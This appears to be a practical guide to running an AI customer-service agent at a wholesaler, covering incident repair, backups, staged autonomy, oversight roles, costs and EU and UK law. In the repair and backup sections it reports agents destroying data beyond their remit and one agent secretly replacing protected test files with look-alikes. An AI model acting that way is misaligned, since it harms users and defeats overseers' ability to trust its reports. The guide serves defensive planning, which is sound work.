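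Suppose the wholesaler's accounting provider changes the format of its reports one weekend, and the firm's tools stop showing earlier credits. When a customer writes again about a claim, the agent finds no credit and requests another. The policy gate and the clerk's screen use the same report, so neither reveals the mistake. The firm issues about seven duplicate credits a day. After 20 working days, the clerk who reads the weekly sample notices that the firm has paid a restaurant twice.

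The clerk presses the switch. An engineer searches the ledger itself for orders with more than one credit and finds 155. Clerks read them all, which takes nearly eight hours at three minutes each, and decide that 15 were genuine second claims. The other 140 credits were wrong. They averaged $200 and totaled $28,000.

The engineers have to repair the tools, because those in an earlier release bundle would misread the new format too. The firm shouldn't restore the ledger from a backup made before the change, because that would remove 460 correct credits and four weeks of invoices and payments along with the 140 wrong credits. Instead, the finance manager sorts the credits by where the money is now.

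| Where the money is | Credits | Value | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer cannot spend it yet | 7 | $1,400 | Cancel the credit |
| Unspent on the customer's account | 75 | $15,000 | Book an equal charge and explain it |
| The customer used it to pay an invoice | 40 | $8,000 | Agree to add it to the next invoice |
| The firm paid it out in cash | 18 | $3,600 | Ask for it back, and write off the rest |

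Chasing a payment costs about $40 in staff time, so the finance manager forgives amounts below that in the last two groups. The firm's contracts may also limit what it can deduct without asking. Every affected customer gets one email, written by a person. The firm also withdraws any duplicate claims it made against carriers.

An ordinary script books the charges. It uses the original credit's number as the reference for each charge, so running it twice cannot charge anyone twice. A clerk checks the first ten charges before the script continues. At the end, the cancelled, charged, recovered and forgiven amounts must add up to $28,000.

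The agent takes no part in the repair. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that wiped a user's home directory while trying to undo its own error. A bad repair can also be hard to detect. Zhuang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent overwrote six deliberately damaged test files it had been told to preserve, then made new damaged files that behaved like the originals but had different contents.

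### Two backups that fell short

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes, according to the summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

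TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed a human factor and denied that an agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that her statement did not rule out AI involvement. Five days after the first report, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. This contradicts the newspaper's sources, but it is the later account and the only one based on an investigation.

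Nobody disputes that the backup failed. A working backup would have saved the edited season no matter who deleted it. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027.

In the other case, an agent clearly did the damage, although the details come from the developer's own account on Reddit. In late July 2026 the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it fix problems without approval. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One of Prisma's commands works out what has changed by emptying and rebuilding a scratch copy called a "shadow database". The agent gave the command the live database's address as the shadow database.

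AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The losses included users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools, according to Antipov. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared completely. The agent reported its mistake only after the data was gone. Backups restored part of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

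Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames such losses on the tool, because Prisma emptied the shadow database without asking for confirmation. Madden works for Prisma and was promoting a new version that doesn't need a shadow database. Antipov puts more of the blame on the agent's unrestricted access. Both explanations fit. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi, a user of the hosting company Railway, describes running the same command and losing every table, so the design can lead people as well as agents to delete data by mistake. A login that could only read the live database would have prevented both losses.

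### How often to back up

A firm needs to set two limits before it chooses a backup schedule. The recovery point objective is how much recent data, measured in time, it can tolerate losing. The recovery time objective is how long it can manage without the system.

Suppose the wholesaler takes 50 orders an hour, and a clerk needs three minutes to re-enter each one from emails and phone notes. Every lost hour of data then takes two and a half hours to re-enter. The director decides that the firm can accept losing one hour of data.

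Each backup records the database as it was when the backup began. If backups start every *t* minutes and take *d* minutes, the worst moment for a disaster is just before one finishes. The newest usable copy is then *t* + *d* minutes old. With *d* = 10,

*t* + 10 ≤ 60, so *t* ≤ 50 minutes.

This assumes that every backup works. To stay within the hour even if one fails, the firm needs

2*t* + 10 ≤ 60, so *t* ≤ 25 minutes.

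The wholesaler therefore backs up its order database every 25 minutes and sends an engineer a message when a backup fails.

The warehouse can work from paper for four hours before it misses the evening lorries, so the recovery time objective is four hours. Finding out what happened may take an hour. Copying back 60 GB at 50 MB a second takes 20 minutes, and checking the result takes another hour. Three clerks can re-enter a lost hour of orders in 50 minutes. The total is 3 hours and 10 minutes, which leaves only 50 minutes for delays.

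Frequent backups don't help if the firm overwrites the good copies before it notices a fault. The duplicate credits went unnoticed for four weeks. The wholesaler keeps every copy for two days and one copy a day for 90 days, so an engineer can look up what a record contained before the fault began. A live replica, a second database that copies every change within seconds, doesn't replace these backups because it copies deletions too.

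The agent's credentials must not give access to the backups. Madden mentions another case in which an agent deleted a database and its snapshots, and PocketOS at first believed it had lost its backups the same way. The wholesaler uses a backup machine in a separate account, which copies data from the database using a read-only password. The systems the agent uses don't store a password for that machine, and only the finance manager can delete copies before they expire.

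Once a month, an engineer restores the latest backup to an empty machine with no connection to the live systems. The engineer compares the number of orders and the account totals with those in the live database, opens ten orders, and records how long the whole process took.

### The incident procedure

The joint guide advises firms to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. The wholesaler's procedure fits on one page, and a printed copy hangs beside the clerks' desks in case the network is down.

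1. **Anyone:** Press the stop switch and write down the time and what you saw. You do not need permission.
2. **Anyone:** Call the engineer on duty. If nobody answers within ten minutes, call the other engineer, then the finance manager.
3. **Engineer:** Confirm that the agent has stopped. Try its old logins, and check the ledger and the sent mail for anything later than the stop.
4. **Engineer:** Copy the logs, the release bundle and the agent's memory before changing anything.
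5. **Clerks:** Answer new email by hand. Check every half-finished case against the ledger.
6. **Director:** Decide who else needs to know, including customers, the insurer and any authority that the law requires the firm to notify.
7. **Engineer:** Find the first wrong action, then search the ledger, the sent mail and the log for others with the same cause. Do not rely on the agent's explanation.
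8. **Finance manager:** Sort the wrong actions into those the firm can cancel, those it can offset and those it cannot undo. Approve a repair for each.
9. **Engineer:** Run the repairs with ordinary scripts, never with the agent. A clerk checks the first ten, and the finance manager checks the totals.
10. **Engineer:** Fix the cause or choose an earlier bundle. Remove suspect notes from memory, replace any credentials that someone may have copied, and restart the inference server.
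11. **Engineer:** Run the test set on the test copy, with the case that went wrong added to it.
12. **Engineer and finance manager:** Agree in writing to restart. Keep the credit tool off for the first day.
13. **Everyone involved:** Meet within a week and choose at least one limit, alert or test to change.

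## Staged release, staffing and legal duties

An agent that has passed its tests has not yet been tried on live email. To build a track record, the firm can first have the agent suggest actions for people to carry out, then let it act on a small share of cases, and then on more. The firm also has to decide who is responsible for the agent and establish what the law requires.

### From proposing to acting

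The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, the agent proposes and a person directs every step. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only for critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, people only check its work afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing autonomy gradually and using continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce it.

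The wholesaler plans four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | Share of email | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Suggests replies and counts of damaged cases; clerks send and credit under their own logins | All 200 a day | 430 credits without an error, and no other customer's data in any draft |
| 2. Act on a few | Sends replies and issues credits after a clerk approves | 20 a day | Four weeks in which every action matches the log, plus one rehearsed stop and one credit reversed for practice |
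| 3. Act on more | The same | 100 a day for four weeks, then all | Three months with no more errors than in stage 1, and clerks catch at least 17 of each month's 20 planted errors |
| 4. Answer simple questions alone | Sends delivery dates in a fixed form; everything else still needs a clerk | All | None, because this is the last stage |

The first stage provides most of the evidence about accuracy. The agent has only read access, so a wrong suggestion does little harm beyond wasting a clerk's time. The screen hides the agent's count until the clerk has entered one, which keeps the two answers independent. At 30 credits a day, 430 credits take 15 working days. In stage 2 the agent handles about three credits a day, so the same evidence would take 143 working days, or about seven months. A firm that starts with a small share of live cases therefore learns very little about rare errors. Stage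 2 tests the live credentials, the approval screen and the repairs.

A good agent can still fail the first condition. An agent that gets one credit in 500 wrong is well within the 0.7% limit, but it has only a 42% chance (0.998⁴³⁰) of getting 430 credits in a row right. With one error, the firm needs 680 credits, which take 23 working days, so the director should not promise a date.

Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises Singapore's advice to limit an early release to certain users or features. The wholesaler limits features, because starting with a few friendly customers would limit the harm but their emails may be easier to handle than the rest. Its harness picks the 20 emails at random. The agent can only send replies in the first week and gets the credit tool in the second, with a daily limit of $1,500 instead of $9,000.

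In stage 4, which never handles credits, the model chooses only which of the sender's orders the question is about. The harness fills in the delivery date from the database, so a planted email cannot add text to the reply.

Certain events send the agent back:

- **To stage 1, after a full stop:** the agent issues a credit or sends an email without the required approval, or a reply with another customer's data goes out.
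- **To stage 1:** the firm changes the model, or no engineer is available for more than a day.
- **Back one stage:** clerks approve two wrong credits in a month, or miss more than three of the planted errors.

Either the business owner or an engineer can move the agent back to an earlier stage, but moving it forward takes both. Going back to stage 1 means revoking the agent's write credentials as well as changing a setting.

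### Who answers for the agent

A May 2026 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reprinted by New Business, lists five responsibilities to assign before connecting an agent to real systems. The wholesaler can assign them to existing staff.

| Responsibility | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Own the agent | The customer service manager, who decides which cases it handles and answers for the results |
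| Approve its access | The customer service manager and the finance manager together |
| Monitor it | The engineer on duty, and a clerk who reads the weekly sample |
| Review incidents | The finance manager, who also looks after security and privacy |
| Stop it | Anyone on the customer service desk |

The finance manager is not a security specialist, so the firm also hires an outside tester for about five days before stage 2 and once a year afterwards. The two engineers built the controls, and when they attack them they will tend to overlook the same weaknesses they missed while building them.

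The NCSC adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene. If the customer service manager's bonus depends on reply times, stopping the agent costs that manager money. The firm should exclude the hours after a stop from the bonus calculation.

According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an organisational chart does not prove that people exercise oversight. The firm needs to show a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. The wholesaler's logs and one-page incident procedure supply most of this evidence.

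### How many hours it takes

Every figure in this table is an estimate for the wholesaler, since the official guides do not say how long their measures take.

| Work | Hours to set up | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Model, server, updates and the tests after them | 40 | 16 |
| Action inventory, approval screen, credentials and policy gate | 140 | 0 |
| Sandbox and network | 80 | 0 |
| Logs, alerts and the weekly sample | 60 | 15 |
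| Test copy and test cases | 100 | 0 |
| Red-teaming, repeated every three months | 85 | 28 |
| Stop switch, backups and drills | 45 | 6 |
| Privacy, contracts, training and reviews | 50 | 4 |
| **Total** | **600** | **69** |

Engineers do about 500 of the setup hours, which is a little over six weeks for two people with no other work. In practice it will probably take three or four months. Engineers also do about 55 of the monthly hours.

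At full release the agent saves the clerks 15 hours and 40 minutes a day, or 313 hours a month, worth $9,400 at $30 an hour. If an engineer costs $75 an hour, upkeep costs about $4,545 a month and setup about $40,500, so the firm recovers the setup cost in a little over eight months. An AI card and the outside tester might add $30,000, which would extend that to about 15 months. If upkeep took twice as many hours as estimated, the firm would save almost nothing.

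### What other firms do

There is little survey data on firms that host their own agent. The closest source is RSM's *Middle Market AI Survey 2026* (2026), which questioned 1,030 managers at companies already using AI in the United States and Canada in March. Nearly all the companies had revenue of at least $30 million. Of the managers, 67% said they set up governance before a pilot, 16% considered it only after something went wrong, and 3% had none. Although 88% agreed that they had the right experts in-house, 52% were also using outside advisers.

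RSM, which sells consulting, reports that among firms that expected to spend more on AI, 41% expected to cut cybersecurity spending to help pay for it. That is a bad choice for any firm connecting an agent to a mailbox. RSM also reports seeing few advanced agent systems among such firms so far, so most of these answers probably concern simpler tools.

Survey results on agents specifically are less reassuring. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, and only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. In a KPMG survey (2026), 63% of leaders required a person to validate agents' output, but neither figure measures how well the checking works.

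The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a problem the wholesaler could also have. An employee who connects a personal AI assistant to the shared mailbox bypasses the policy gate, the log and the stop switch. Once a month, an engineer should list every program with access to the mail and accounting systems and remove any that nobody can explain.

### When not to build an agent

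The wholesaler should first try the simpler, lower-risk solutions that the joint guide suggests, and drop any tasks of little value. Suppose a page that shows delivery dates removes 40 of the day's 200 emails, and half of the 30 damage claims arrive through a web form that calculates the credit for a clerk to approve. The page saves 4 hours a day and the form saves 45 minutes. Neither uses a language model, so there is no risk of prompt injection.

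That leaves 145 emails, on which the agent would still save 11 hours and 35 minutes a day. For the wholesaler, the agent is therefore worth having after the simpler fixes. A smaller firm may find that it isn't. The agent saves about $2.35 of clerk time per email, so the number of emails a day that just covers the upkeep over 20 working days is

$4,545 ÷ (20 × $2.35) ≈ 97.

A firm with fewer than about 100 suitable emails a day would lose money running its own agent, even if setup were free.

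Buying a managed agent makes more sense for such a firm, and for any firm without the staff to maintain a server. The vendor can spread the cost of red-teaming over many customers, though the buyer still has to set limits, approve actions and read samples. Before signing, the buyer should check that it can export the logs, limit the agent's credentials, stop the agent without the vendor's help and get notice of model changes. The contract should say how quickly the vendor must report a breach and who pays for the agent's mistakes. In RSM's survey, 54% of firms were building AI capabilities and 52% were buying them, so some were doing both.

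### The EU AI Act

The AI Act can apply to a firm outside the European Union if people inside it use the system's output, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for employment decisions, education, creditworthiness, biometrics and critical infrastructure. An agent that credits customers for broken goods is not on that list. The wholesaler could later turn its agent into a high-risk system without noticing, for instance by letting it decide which café owners may buy on account, sort job applications or score the clerks' work.

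The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A private firm's system that is already in service on the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A firm that replaces its model every year should not rely on that exemption.

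European Commission's *Article 26* lists what a firm using a high-risk system will have to do:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
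- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise;
- tell employees and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

The wholesaler already does most of this, but it might need to change its log retention, because it deletes email text after 90 days and keeps only the records for longer. If it ever used the agent for a high-risk purpose, it would have to determine whether the email text counts as part of the log. Even then, data-protection law would forbid keeping personal data longer than necessary.

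The Omnibus also lowered the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 staff and meet a financial limit. The wholesaler has 250 employees, just too many to count as a small or medium-sized firm. For most breaches, the maximum for a small mid-cap is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a firm with a turnover of €60 million would face at most €1.8 million.

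Firms must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. Since 2 August 2026, people who deal directly with a new AI system must also be told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. It is debatable whether this covers a reply that a clerk has read and approved, but it clearly matters once the agent replies without review. The wholesaler adds a line disclosing the use of AI to every reply from the start. The Act's separate rule on marking machine-written text so that software can detect it may also apply, and is worth a short consultation with a lawyer.

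### When a deployer becomes a provider

The Act distinguishes deployers, who use a system, from providers, who develop one and supply it or put it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a firm that builds its own agent is probably a provider as soon as it starts using it, even without fine-tuning. This matters little for ordinary uses, but for a high-risk use the firm would need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment before launch, and would have to report serious incidents to the authorities itself.

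A firm that buys an agent also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new one with documents and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Fine-tuning raises a second question, because the developers of general-purpose models have duties of their own. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original figure is unknown, the limit for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the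 wholesaler fine-tuned its 27-billion-parameter model once on 50,000 emails of 400 tokens each, it would use

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about 10,000 times below the limit. Ordinary fine-tuning will not make a firm this size a model provider. It could still count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because that test looks at the effect on the system.

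### Data protection

Data-protection law affects the wholesaler more than the AI Act does, and the postponement didn't change it. The name and phone number of the person who wrote the email are personal data, though a limited company's prices are not. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm needs a lawful reason to process this data, must keep no more than it needs, and must assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. A two-page assessment is sensible even if the law does not require one.

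If a clerk notices at four o'clock on Friday that an approved reply contained another café owner's name, mobile number and payment dispute, the firm has until four on Monday to notify the regulator, because the 72-hour limit includes the weekend. The firm doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must still record the breach. If the risk to the café owner is high, the firm must tell that person too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a 96-hour limit that would apply only to high-risk breaches, so the engineers should check the current rule when they print the incident procedure. A wholesaler of food or drink in the EU may also fall under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

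The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a $200 credit probably does not have such an effect. A clerk also makes the final decision, but a clerk who approves everything would give the wholesaler little legal protection. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

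| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law | AI Act | No general equivalent | Mostly state laws on particular uses |
| Data breach | Regulator within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely | The same | A separate law in each state, often limited to data such as social security or bank account numbers |
| Automated decisions | Restricted if the effects are significant | Broadly allowed with safeguards, with tighter rules for sensitive data | No general rule; California's rules on significant decisions start on 1 January 2027 for larger businesses |

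In the UK, much of what applies specifically to agents is advice rather than law. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports interim recommendations from 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. They include deciding how much autonomy a system needs and reassessing it regularly. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* notes that the recommendations are also meant for small and medium organisations. A US firm may face few AI rules, but federal and state law still prohibits deceiving customers, including in emails that an agent writes.

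### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

Courts have decided few cases about agents, but an earlier chatbot case is instructive. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, an agent's email promising a full refund looks similar, and a firm that had let the agent send it would struggle to disown it.

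Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The firm is unlikely to recover any loss from the model's developer, because models released under permissive licences such as Apache-2.0 come without any warranty.

Insurance may not cover losses caused by the agent. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data company Verisk to general liability policies, excluding claims that arise from generative AI. The clauses are optional, so two similar firms may have different cover. Before stage 2, the finance manager should ask the insurer in writing whether the firm's policies cover a wrong credit, a leaked price list and a payment to a stranger who deceived the agent. Some fraud policies were written for cases in which a thief deceives an employee,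 so they may not cover the last case.
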